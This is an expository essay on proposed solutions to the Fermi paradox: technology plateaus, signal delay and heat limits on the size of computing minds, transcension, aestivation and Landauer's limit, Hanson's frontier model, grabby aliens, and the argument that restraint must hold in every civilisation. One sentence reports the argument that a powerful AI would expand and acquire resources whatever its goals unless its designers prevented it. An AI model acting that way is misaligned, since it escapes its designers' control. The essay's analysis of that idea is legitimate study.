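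Corbet suggests two ways around this problem. First, civilisations might detect one another's stray radio signals and lose interest before they build any probes. He notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a planet like Earth up to about 650 light-years away. Second, probes might have come and gone, or be too small to have been noticed. But radio can prevent exploration only if it works well enough for every civilisation to find its neighbours in time. Corbet says the weakest part of his argument may be that it requires civilisations to be close enough together to halt exploration, or that none of them want self-replicating probes.

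It is also doubtful that boredom would motivate every machine. A superintelligence might study thousands of similar planets because the small differences between them interested it. A lack of new discoveries weakens curiosity as a reason to expand, but not other reasons, such as seeking materials or safety.

### Whether technology levels off

Corbet bases his expectation of a plateau partly on signs that progress is already slowing. He cites Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), who found that scientific papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to set later work on a new course. He also points to slower improvement in computer chips and the fastest supercomputers. Vallstrom cites the same finding about papers and patents, along with falling research productivity, as evidence of diminishing returns to research.

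Total progress can continue even as productivity per researcher falls. If each researcher achieves half as much but there are twice as many researchers, knowledge advances as fast as before. Vallstrom himself cites an estimate that scientific output doubles every nine years, although the number of publications is a poor measure of their importance.

A slowdown in technological progress also cannot show whether technology has a ceiling. If the level of technology follows √x or ln x, where x is total research effort, it has no upper bound, but if it follows x/(x + 1), it has one. A few decades of records could fit any of these curves, and a trend in human research might reflect crowded fields or cautious funding as much as the limits of nature.

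AI might offset falling human research productivity by doing more of the research, but faster research would not show how high the ceiling on technology is. A civilisation that does research twice as fast reaches any ceiling in half the time, which hardly matters over billions of years.

Any such speed-up might also be smaller outside software. Researchers can test many programs in minutes, whereas engines and mining machines take much longer to build and test. Corbet likewise suggests that even runaway progress in AI would change the virtual world far more than the physical one.

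Physics gives firmer evidence of ultimate limits. As far as anyone knows, nothing can travel faster than light, every machine produces waste heat, and no process can extract more energy from matter than its mass contains. But these limits are far above what settling a galaxy requires. Wright and colleagues assume ships no faster than probes that humans have already launched. The difficult part would be keeping machinery working for 100,000 years and building new ships on arrival. A technological ceiling could explain the silence by itself only if it made one of those abilities permanently impossible. Neither the slowdown in human research nor any known law of physics implies a ceiling that low.

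## Why a computing mind might stay compact or wait

A capable civilisation could physically cross the galaxy, but a superintelligence that mainly wants to think may have little use for the stars it reaches. It needs matter that can compute and energy to run it. Signals take so long to travel between stars that a widely spread mind would think slowly, and the same energy might support far more thinking in a colder universe. Several writers have therefore suggested that old minds stay small or are waiting for the universe to cool.

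### Signal delay and the size of a mind

Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, about planet-sized computers, compares the time a signal takes to cross a mind with the time each part takes for one step of its own work. In a human brain the two are roughly equal. Signals take up to a tenth of a second, and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. For a spherical computer to match this, light must be able to cross it within one step, so its radius R can be at most

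R = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the length of a step. At a billion steps per second, R is 15 centimetres. A planet-sized computer would have to slow down to 25 steps per second to keep its parts together.

The table shows what happens if larger systems keep running at a billion steps per second. The last column gives the time a neuron firing 100 times a second would need for the same number of steps.

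| System | Distance across | Light-crossing time | Steps taken meanwhile | Time for a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | 12,000 km | 0.04 seconds | 40 million | 5 days |
| Swarm reaching to Earth's orbit | 300 million km | 1,000 seconds | 1 trillion | 300 years |
| Galaxy | 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 3 billion trillion | 1 trillion years |

A mind could slow down to match its size, but a galaxy-wide mind that took one step each time a signal crossed the galaxy would have completed only about 100,000 steps since the galaxy formed, roughly the number of times a neuron can fire in 17 minutes.

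Beyond a certain size, then, adding matter to a fast-thinking mind produces separate minds nearby instead of improving the original. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on hypothetical computers powered by stars or black holes, suggests that delay may matter more than power in determining whether such a system is one intelligence or a loose federation. In one example, a shell of computers surrounds a large black hole at a distance of one parsec, so a signal from the centre takes 3.3 years to reach it.

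A mind's maximum size depends on how quickly it has to act as a whole. Sandberg (1999) estimated in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a mind running at human speed could extend about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. But he pointed out that brains already work around delay. Fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, while slower, higher-level systems guide them. A larger mind could add more levels, and the highest might take years to make each decision.

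A mind spread across a galaxy would need its parts to agree. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) cites a theorem that a single failed part can prevent a distributed system from reaching agreement in a finite time if messages can take arbitrarily long. Engineers avoid this problem by setting a deadline for replies, but across a galaxy the deadline would have to be at least 200,000 years.

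Signal delay matters much less for work that divides into independent pieces. A hundred billion computers could each search for a different proof and send back only what they found. Delay therefore supports Vallstrom's claim of diminishing returns for closely connected thought, but not for every kind of computing.

Heat also limits the size of a fast mind, because a computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. By Sandberg's figures, a sphere with no cooling system that produces 100 watts per cubic centimetre would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres. Slower computers can be much larger. In one design he considers, running at 3 per cent of full speed reduces the heat a thousandfold and raises the maximum radius from 470 metres to 470 kilometres.

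### Ćirković's city-states

In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) uses signal delay as one of several arguments against galactic expansion. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to use the resources of more stars, with a "city-state", which tries to make the best use of its home system. Growing beyond some critical size would make the city-state less efficient because of delays, noise and limited bandwidth. The city-state might fetch resources from nearby systems without settling them, and it would watch the rest of the galaxy through tiny probes.

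Like Rees and Livio, Ćirković assumes that the urge to expand comes from biological evolution, so minds that no longer reproduce biologically should lose it. He expects them to prefer shaping digital worlds, which they can change at will, to rearranging physical matter.

However, selection doesn't require biology, and it could restore the urge to expand in machines that copy themselves with variations. Expansion can also serve other goals. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would tend to expand and acquire resources whatever its goals, unless its designers carefully prevented this. Even Ćirković's ideal of efficiency could be a reason to expand. He imagines civilisations for which "every single photon counts", but a city-state would leave nearly all the galaxy's starlight unused.

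He also notes that a civilisation need not leave home when its star runs out of fuel, because fusion converts less than 1 per cent of a star's mass into energy and the gravity of the remnant could supply at least ten times as much. This removes one motive for migration. He further argues that conquest takes a lot of resources, that settlers would contaminate living worlds, and that forces built for conquest could be turned against their own citizens. These concerns give machines little reason to avoid lifeless, unclaimed systems. He considers his appeal to human history, in which city-states greatly outnumber empires, his weakest argument.

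Ćirković also expects city-states to be nearly invisible, since the light and radio waves that reveal a civilisation are wasted energy. But he defines an advanced civilisation as one that uses all the energy of its planetary system, and nearly all of that energy would end up as waste heat. Greater efficiency would allow more thinking per watt without reducing the total energy used, so a city-state would still emit about as much power in the infrared as its star had produced. It would be harder to find than a galaxy full of such systems, but it would have to use much less power to be dark.

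### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart takes the idea of turning inward much further. His paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", using ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of matter until it reaches something like a black hole. He argues that black holes may be ideal places to compute, collect energy and merge with other civilisations. They would also offer a kind of travel into the future, because time passes more slowly near them. The broader idea that civilisations become unrecognisable is much older, and Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) credits it to the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

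Smart's argument depends less than Ćirković's on what minds want. He compares transcension to the development of an embryo, which follows much the same course in every member of a species. He would consider a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare among mature civilisations.

The analogy with embryos is weak because embryos develop alike by inheriting genes that selection has refined over many generations, and unrelated civilisations share no such inheritance. Smart suggests that black holes may produce new universes, on which a form of natural selection could act. That might supply the missing inheritance, but there is no evidence that universes reproduce. A civilisation could also value dense computing and still leave machines outside. Ivliev argues that preferring inward computation rules out backups elsewhere only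 if more computation at home is always the better use of resources.

The hypothesis predicts that a young civilisation's radio leakage and the visible signs of life on its planet will disappear once it transcends. It also predicts that living planets will be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy's habitable region than farther out, because the oldest civilisations should lie in that ring. Astronomers would need to find many living planets before they could test this.

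### Landauer's limit

Even a mind that never leaves home needs energy to think, and physics sets a minimum for one part of the process. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit may be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so the memory has fewer possible states and therefore less entropy, or disorder. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. At temperature T, they do this by absorbing heat of at least

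E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This minimum is called Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961.

| Surroundings | Temperature | Minimum energy per erased bit |
|---|---|---|
| Warm room | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
| Cosmic background radiation today | 2.7 K | 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules |

A joule can therefore erase about 111 times as many bits in deep space as in a warm room. Refrigerating the computer does not avoid the limit, because a refrigerator uses energy to push heat into its warmer surroundings.

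A reversible computer can avoid most erasures by using only steps it could run backwards. But it still has to correct errors, and correction turns several possible faulty states into one correct state, which erases information and uses energy. A mind with a fixed supply of fuel can therefore perform only a finite number of corrections.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The universe is cooling as it expands, so a mind that saved its fuel might eventually compute much more with it. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that the galaxy may seem empty because advanced civilisations are aestivating, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season, until the universe is colder.

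The background radiation will not cool to absolute zero. In a universe whose expansion is accelerating, its temperature should level off at about 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K, in roughly 1.4 trillion years. Because the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, the same fuel would then allow more erasures by a factor of

2.7 ÷ (2.67 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 10³⁰.

At that temperature, converting the Earth's mass into energy would support more computing than converting the mass of the observable universe would today. Starting early would waste fuel, since most of the gain comes near the end of the wait. A mind that could pause itself would not experience the delay.

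Waiting could appeal even to a mind with diminishing returns from computing. If benefit grows with the natural logarithm of total computing, multiplying that total by 10³⁰ through waiting would add about 69 units of benefit, while expanding from one star to a galaxy of a hundred billion would add about 25.

The gain would probably be much smaller than 10³⁰, because a working computer warms itself. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies, using one watt in total, would stay at about 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ K, ten billion billion times the final background temperature. To get close to the full gain, it would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years between erasures. They also find that below about 10⁻⁸ K, which the background should reach in roughly 270 billion years, quantum effects replace heat as the main source of errors. They consider 10⁻⁸ K a more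 realistic working temperature. The gain would then be about 270 million, which is still a strong incentive to wait.

### Why waiting may gain little

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation has no need to wait yet, because it can erase bits now without reducing what it could gain later. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to push entropy into surroundings at temperature T, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed that those surroundings had to be the background radiation. But any system that has not yet reached its maximum entropy can absorb entropy too. The universe is full of such systems, including every pair of objects at different temperatures.

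Suppose a civilisation has two metal blocks, one at 400 K and one at 100 K, each of which gains or loses 1,000 joules for every kelvin its temperature changes. An engine running on the heat flow between them can power the erasure of memory and push the resulting entropy into the colder block. This can continue until both blocks reach 250 K, by which point their total entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(250² ÷ (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin.

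Dividing by k ln 2, the entropy of one bit, gives about 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the background radiation does not enter the calculation, so waiting for it to fall would not increase the number.

Once the blocks have evened out, a civilisation can exploit only the difference between them and the sky, and waiting would increase what the blocks could yield. But Bennett and colleagues point out that the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container and use it as another block. They conclude that it could have reason to wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within that matter.

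The critique undermines the main reason for waiting, although its simple model omits some features of the real universe, such as the difficulty of exchanging heat with ever thinner radiation. The critique also implies that the cooling of the universe is a reason to expand. Even cold, inert matter is useful for building containers, so a civilisation that wants as much computing as possible should try to control as much of the universe as it can.

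### What distant matter is still good for

Signal delay limits how far one mind can extend, but the mind can still own resources beyond that range. A fuel store or an archive can operate under standing instructions for thousands of years, and a shipment that takes a million years may still be worthwhile to a mind that plans trillions of years ahead.

Such a mind would not need the shipment soon. If it could convert all the Sun's mass into energy, it could run at the Sun's present output for about 14 trillion years. That might be enough for a mind that wanted a large but limited amount of thought, but one that wanted as much as possible could double its total by adding a second star, however compact its machinery was.

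A civilisation that planned to wait 1.4 trillion years would have to collect any distant matter it wanted early on. Sandberg and colleagues note that the accelerating expansion of the universe will cut the Milky Way and its close neighbours off from other groups of galaxies in about 100 billion years, less than a tenth of the way through the wait. They calculate that, under optimistic assumptions, a civilisation could increase the mass of its home supercluster about 2,700 times before then, but doing so would use up more than 90 per cent of the matter within reach and would be very conspicuous. According to Williams, Vallstrom suggests looking for a subtler sign, namely groupings of galaxies that will be unusually useful in the far future and that appear in the recent universe but not in the very early one.

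Storing matter where it already lies would be less noticeable. Because stars lose so little of their mass as light, a civilisation that could convert the rest into energy would have little reason to put them out. But it might want to prevent very massive stars from forming, because they collapse into black holes and lock matter away. Adding dust to gas clouds could make them form smaller stars instead, and astronomers might notice a shortage of bright blue stars.

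A sleeping civilisation would also have to guard its matter, since rivals could take anything left unprotected. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that civilisations which wait at home cannot explain the silence, because they would not stop less patient ones from spreading. In their version, the sleepers first expand, settle their internal disagreements, and leave machines behind to prevent newcomers from launching self-replicating probes. If the Milky Way belonged to such a civilisation, some of those machines would probably have to be close enough to the Sun to stop humanity from launching probes of this kind.

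## How competition selects for fast expansion

A mind that has no use for distant stars can leave them alone, but other minds may take them. If some minds in a galaxy stay at home and others spread, those that spread will end up holding most of it, even if they were rare at first.

In Hanson's model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), selection favours whoever expands fastest. Earlier writers had argued the opposite. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth, and that only those that give up material goals survive the resulting crisis. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive societies destroy themselves once they have powerful enough weapons, which leaves the galaxy to peaceful ones. Hanson quoted both arguments as examples of astronomers' intuitions about society, which he, as an economist,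 wanted to replace with a formal model.

Both kinds of selection could operate in the same civilisation. Its members might survive their early weapons because they cooperate, and then send out colonies that compete for empty systems.

### Hanson's frontier

Hanson calls a colonising craft a seed. Much like a self-replicating probe, it founds a colony that later launches its own seeds. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, and that each colony can act on its own values. In his model, nobody can enforce property rights in an empty system, so whoever arrives first keeps it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the expansion has lasted long enough for small differences in behaviour to add up.

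At the open frontier, the average number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A).

- R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, after paying for the launch facility.
- C is the resources needed for each seed.
- A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

R divided by C is the number of seeds launched. If a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives, G is 1,000.

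Such a surplus cannot last at the frontier. A colony with G above 1 could launch its seeds sooner, or aim them at more distant stars, and still replace itself. Its descendants would reach the empty systems first and become the new frontier. This continues until G = 1, when colonies have no spare survivors to trade for speed. At that point a colony may launch a million seeds, but on average only one founds a new colony. Among strategies with G = 1, the one with the highest average speed prevails, counting time spent growing as well as time in flight.

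Suppose that half the seeds still in flight fail every five light-years. The longest hop that a million seeds can sustain is then the distance x at which one survivor remains:

2^(x/5) = 1,000,000, so x = 5 × log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 100 light-years.

Doubling the number of seeds adds only five light-years to the hop, so a colony has to judge how long to keep growing. Suppose it takes 50 years to establish itself, then doubles its stock of seeds every ten years, and its seeds fly at half the speed of light. After 20 doublings, in year 250, it has about a million seeds. The hop takes another 200 years, so the frontier advances 100 light-years in 450 years, or 22.2 per cent of light speed. Waiting for one more doubling would give 105 light-years in 470 years, or 22.3 per cent, so the colony should wait. But if growth has slowed and the next doubling would take 20 years, waiting would give 105 light-years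 in 480 years, or 21.9 per cent, so the colony should launch at once.

Hanson proves that when the failure rate per light-year is constant, frontier colonies launch only after their local growth has begun to slow. If the earliest colonists did the same, they would stay in their home system until its economic growth slowed. That delay would be short on a galactic timescale, since energy use growing at even 1 per cent a year would reach a star's whole output in a few thousand years.

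In this model, competition selects for fast expansion even if nobody wants an empire. Colonists may value comfort, art or contemplation, but any lineage that gives up speed for them falls behind the frontier.

### When a civilisation loses control of its colonies

A civilisation that could make every colony follow the same rules could also make them all expand slowly or not at all. In his later book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson considers when such control would fail. While the home system is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced fleets to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth and innovation slow, its fleets lose that advantage.

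Suppose rebels leave at half the speed of light, and the authorities send a fleet after them 1,000 years later, when they are 500 light-years away. A fleet that flies at 60 per cent of light speed gains a tenth of a light-year per year and catches them after 5,000 years, but a fleet with the same engines as the rebels never catches them. Corbet offered a plateau in technology as a reason for a quiet galaxy, but a plateau would also make it harder to bring back anyone who had left.

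Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants. By Hart's reasoning, even a group that small could be enough for expansion to happen, so a theory of restraint has to explain why it never does, perhaps because agreements made before the first launch prevent it.

### Why the settled interior could look empty

Hanson concluded that a region settled long ago could still contain large quiet areas, with plenty of unused resources and untouched systems like ours. In the example above, a frontier colony founds only one new colony to replace itself, although thousands of systems lie within range.

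Colonists who fall behind would settle some of the other systems, but they too would hurry to take the resources that allow rapid growth, launch their seeds and try to regain the frontier. They would have little reason to send signals to strangers or to start slow projects such as Dyson spheres. In the model, the share of systems that colonists occupy also never reaches 100 per cent. As empty systems become scarce, more seeds reach systems that are already taken, and eventually launching them is no longer worthwhile.

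An abandoned region would still show traces. Hanson suggested looking for a shortage of the resources that best support rapid growth, and for debris or exhaust from seeds. He also expected a wall of active colonisation at some distance from Earth, but thought more work was needed to tell whether the model agreed with astronomical observations.

The explanation becomes less convincing as time passes. A frontier moving at 22 per cent of light speed would cross the Milky Way in about 450,000 years. After that, those left behind would have almost no chance of catching up, and the leftover starlight and asteroids would be available to anyone content to grow slowly. Behind the frontier, selection would favour living on these leftovers over the fast expansion it rewards at the frontier. Over billions of years, some lineage would probably find a use for them. In his later chapter, Hanson himself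 expects most good sites behind the frontier to be occupied and suggests that parasites and predators might live off the colonists there.

Restrained minds could live in the interior too. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need to capture it, although long-range weapons might still destroy it. If he is right, competition would not eliminate minds that stay at home. They would keep their own systems while expanders took the rest.

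### What a race uses up

A "commons" is a resource that anyone may take, and Hanson's title refers to the danger that competitors will burn much of the universe to reach it first. A simple game shows how this could happen. Two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They spend amounts a and b, measured in galaxies, and divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending. The civilisation that spends a ends up with

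0.5 − a + a / (a + b).

If one civilisation burns a units of resources and its rival burns b, each extra unit the first burns wins it b / (a + b)² units of the second galaxy, so it keeps burning more until that gain falls to 1. Both civilisations are in the same position, so a = b and the condition becomes 1 / (4a) = 1, or a = 0.25. Each burns half of what it had, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75. If they had agreed to share the second galaxy, each would have ended with 1.

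Total waste grows with the number of competitors. If n civilisations each start with 1/n of the first galaxy, the same calculation shows that each spends (n − 1) / n², for a total of (n − 1) / n.

| Civilisations | Each starts with | Each spends | Each ends with | Each would have after sharing peacefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |

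With a hundred competitors, the race burns 99 per cent of the first galaxy, and each civilisation ends up barely richer than it began.

Diminishing returns do not slow this race. If each civilisation's benefit is the logarithm of its total holdings, benefit always rises with holdings, so the spending that maximises holdings also maximises benefit. In the two-player game, each civilisation still spends 0.25.

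Uncertainty changes the result. Suppose that one side wins the whole second galaxy by chance, with probability a / (a + b) for the civilisation that spends a. The loser is left with only 0.5 − a, and with logarithmic benefits a poor outcome weighs heavily. The two sides are in equilibrium when

ln[(1.5 − a) / (0.5 − a)] / (4a) = ½ × [1 / (1.5 − a) + 1 / (0.5 − a)].

The left side is a civilisation's gain from a better chance of winning, and the right side is its loss from having less left over whether it wins or not. The solution is a ≈ 0.18, so each civilisation burns 36 per cent of its holdings instead of 50 per cent. Diminishing returns make the competitors more cautious here, but they still race. Only a civilisation that wanted nothing more than it already had would stay out of the race, and even it might want to keep a dangerous neighbour from growing.

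### How much speed is worth buying

The game assumes that more spending always wins a larger share, which may be false near the speed of light. A probe of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy

E = (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²).

| Speed, as a fraction of light speed | Kinetic energy, in units of mc² | Time to travel 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,000,000 years |
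| 0.5 | 0.15 | 200,000 years |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 111,000 years |
| 0.99 | 6.1 | 101,000 years |
| 0.999 | 21.4 | 100,100 years |

Reaching 0.999 of light speed takes three and a half times as much energy as reaching 0.99 and shortens the journey by less than 1 per cent. A civilisation that controls a star could supply enough energy for 0.99. Accelerating a hundred billion probes of 1,000 tonnes each to that speed, enough for every star in the galaxy, would take a little over four years of the Sun's output. Braking and engine losses could multiply this figure many times, and it would still be small compared with the energy of a galaxy. Competitors might therefore reach nearly the best possible speed without using much of their resources.

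They could still put more resources into extra probes or armed escorts. If probes can make only short hops, each newly settled region also adds more targets to fight over. How much a race would waste therefore depends on technology that nobody has built yet. If high speeds took few resources, that would only reduce the waste, and it would also make rapid expansion easier, so it doesn't help explain an unsettled galaxy.

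A civilisation with other aims need not fall far behind in such a race. For example, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can first behave just like a rival that wants only to spread. Once no reachable galaxies remain unclaimed, it can use its territory for the lives it values. Its probes would have to carry extra instructions, but these would add very little to the engineering and navigation data they need anyway. If the extra load slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years, which would matter far less than chance delays along the way.

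Even that tiny handicap would eventually decide the race if the distance were unlimited. But cosmic expansion puts all galaxies beyond some billions of light-years out of reach, so selection can act only over a limited distance. Machines can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes them less likely than living things to drift towards the values that spread fastest. The plan does require every colony to keep to its long-term purpose for billions of years, and to stop competing when the time comes.

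Patience could therefore let a civilisation keep its values despite the competition to expand, but this gives Vallstrom little support, because the patient civilisation keeps its share only by expanding as fast as everyone else. It also has enormous resources left at the end, and if it used them to support life, it would probably be easier to see than colonists who took what they needed and left.

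### Fast and slow reproduction

Vallstrom argues in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* that surplus copies would have nowhere to go, and he also offers biological evidence that evolution need not favour fast reproduction. He cites a study which found that animal species generally do not maximise reproduction, and he points to falling human fertility. By his figures, births worldwide peaked in 2012 and the number of children under five peaked in 2017.

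Vallstrom also draws on life history theory, which studies how organisms divide their effort between growth, survival and reproduction. An organism with a fast strategy reproduces early and often, while one with a slow strategy has fewer offspring and invests more in each. Vallstrom cites a rule that when illness and death are rare and resources are plentiful, high population density and social competition predict slower strategies, while low density predicts faster ones.

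A frontier has abundant resources and hardly any neighbours, so this rule predicts fast strategies where Vallstrom's argument requires restraint. The rule could describe an old, crowded home system whose inhabitants rarely reproduce, but it also predicts that if a few of them left for an empty region, their descendants would reproduce faster.

Falling human fertility is weak evidence too. The decline has lasted only a few generations, and some groups may continue to have large families while the average falls. If those groups pass on whatever makes them do so, their share of the population will grow. A civilisation of machines could likewise have a falling average rate of copying while a small minority kept multiplying.

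Vallstrom's point about surplus copies agrees with Hanson's model, in which a frontier colony leaves only one successor on average. But selection in that model still favors faster lineages.

### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model expansion across the universe. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and lasts unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. They think some such civilisations are likely because species, cultures and organisations on Earth tend to spread into unoccupied territory when they can. Even if grabby civilisations are rare, they could affect far more of the universe than all other civilisations combined.

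The model grew out of a puzzle about time. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of roughly 2,000. If planets around those stars can support advanced life, most civilisations should arise in the distant future. The puzzle becomes sharper if evolution has to pass through "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to

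tⁿ.

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable longer than 50 billion years.

Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity appeared so early. Once they have filled the universe, no empty space is left for new civilisations to arise in, so any civilisation that sees no others must have appeared before they arrived.

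The model has three parameters.

- **The number of hard steps.** If a planet completes n hard steps in the time available, they divide that time into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after it began, which suggests 12.5 steps, and about 1.1 billion years remain for complex life, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use n = 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 that also allows for adjustments when moving from single planets to large volumes of space.
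- **The rate at which grabby civilisations appear.** They treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations begin. Humans may never become grabby, but in their view the date at which humans might do so is still informative.
- **The speed of expansion.** They infer this from the lack of visibly altered regions in the sky.

The inference about speed depends on how long a civilisation would be visible before it arrived. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, light from a civilisation that began a billion light-years away takes a billion years to reach Earth. If the civilisation spreads at a tenth of light speed, it arrives nine billion years after its first light does. At nine-tenths of light speed, the gap is only about 110 million years. Since humans see no such civilisation, expansion below about a third of light speed is unlikely in this model.

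Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. They also estimate that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that humanity's descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. On this account, the Milky Way is unsettled because expanders are extremely rare and none has had time to get here, which could be true even if no civilisation chose to limit its expansion.

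In the model with n = 6, there must be more than 10,000 non-grabby civilisations for every grabby one before we should expect even one other to have ever lived in the Milky Way. If each lasts a million years, the ratio must exceed ten million before we should expect one to be active now. Superintelligences might last much longer, which would bring the second ratio closer to the first. Even so, the model gives us reason to expect Vallstrom's old, restrained minds in our galaxy only if fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 gave rise to an expander.

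Hanson and colleagues used the empty sky to estimate how fast expanders spread, so the empty sky cannot also confirm their model, and the model gives no independent evidence that expanders exist. They also assume that expanders visibly change their territory, whereas in Hanson's 1998 model, a settled region could look natural. They accept that the changes might be too subtle for astronomers to have noticed. If so, the empty sky does not rule out slow expansion, and searches might find the borders of occupied regions as faint circular arcs.

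### The dispute over hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed hard steps in 1983. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year lifetime, although evolution and the ageing of stars seemed unrelated. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, humans should have found themselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that humanity was a rare success.

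*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) examines five common candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which makes it look improbable. The paper offers two reasons other than improbability why an event might appear unique.

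The evidence of other origins may have disappeared. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. They then found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If that small group had lived and died out a billion years earlier, scientists would probably never have recognised it as a separate origin.

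The first success may also have prevented later ones. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted any newcomers before they became efficient. The oxygen the bacteria released then destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so life could not easily start again.

Mills and colleagues attribute humanity's late arrival to the slow change of Earth's environment. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason for a long delay, but the slow rise in oxygen is one. Evolution may have produced each new development fairly quickly once the environment allowed it.

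They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Oxygen might build up only rarely, or too slowly on most planets, which would replace the biological hard steps with a geological one. But if they are right that none of the steps was hard, the grabby aliens model loses the basis for its power law. Civilisations would tend to appear a few billion years after their planets formed, however long their stars lasted. Humanity would look much less early, and there would be less need to explain its timing by a deadline that expanding civilisations set.

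Hanson's account of the frontier would still hold without hard steps, because it concerns what happens after colonists leave home, not how often intelligence evolves. But civilisations would probably be more common, and some could be much older than humanity on planets where oxygen built up faster than on Earth. More civilisations would mean more chances for one to start an expanding frontier, so restraint would have to be more reliable to explain why none has reached us. Vallstrom cites the same reassessment of hard steps in discussing whether complex life is likely.

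## Whether restraint could hold in every civilisation

Even if Vallstrom is right about almost every civilisation, the argument does not explain an unsettled galaxy, because a single expanding civilisation could settle it. The explanation works only if restraint holds in every civilisation, or if someone stops those in which it fails.

### One exception is enough

Hart made this objection in 1975 with his imagined inhabitants of Vega. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake he identified, which is applying an explanation that could fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species in the galaxy's history. Unanimity would be easier if only a few species ever reached space, but accepting that means accepting most of Hart's conclusion that such species are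 rare or absent.

Let N be the number of civilisations that could have expanded, and p the chance that any one of them ever did. If they act independently, the chance that none expanded is

(1 − p)^N.

| Civilisations | Highest p that leaves an even chance of no expander | Highest p that leaves a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.005% |
| 100,000 | 0.0007% | 0.00005% |

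If 100,000 civilisations act independently, each must have less than about a 7 in a million chance of expanding for it to be more likely than not that none does. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the probability that none expanded would be less than one in 10⁴³⁶.

These limits apply to a civilisation's whole history. One that lasts 100 million years and might change its mind once every thousand years has 100,000 opportunities to start expanding, so its chance of doing so each time would have to be below about 7 in 100 billion. Wright and colleagues add that a species is not a single decision-maker. European culture before the fifteenth century had little interest in crossing the Atlantic, but small groups of Europeans crossed it anyway.

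### The same argument between galaxies

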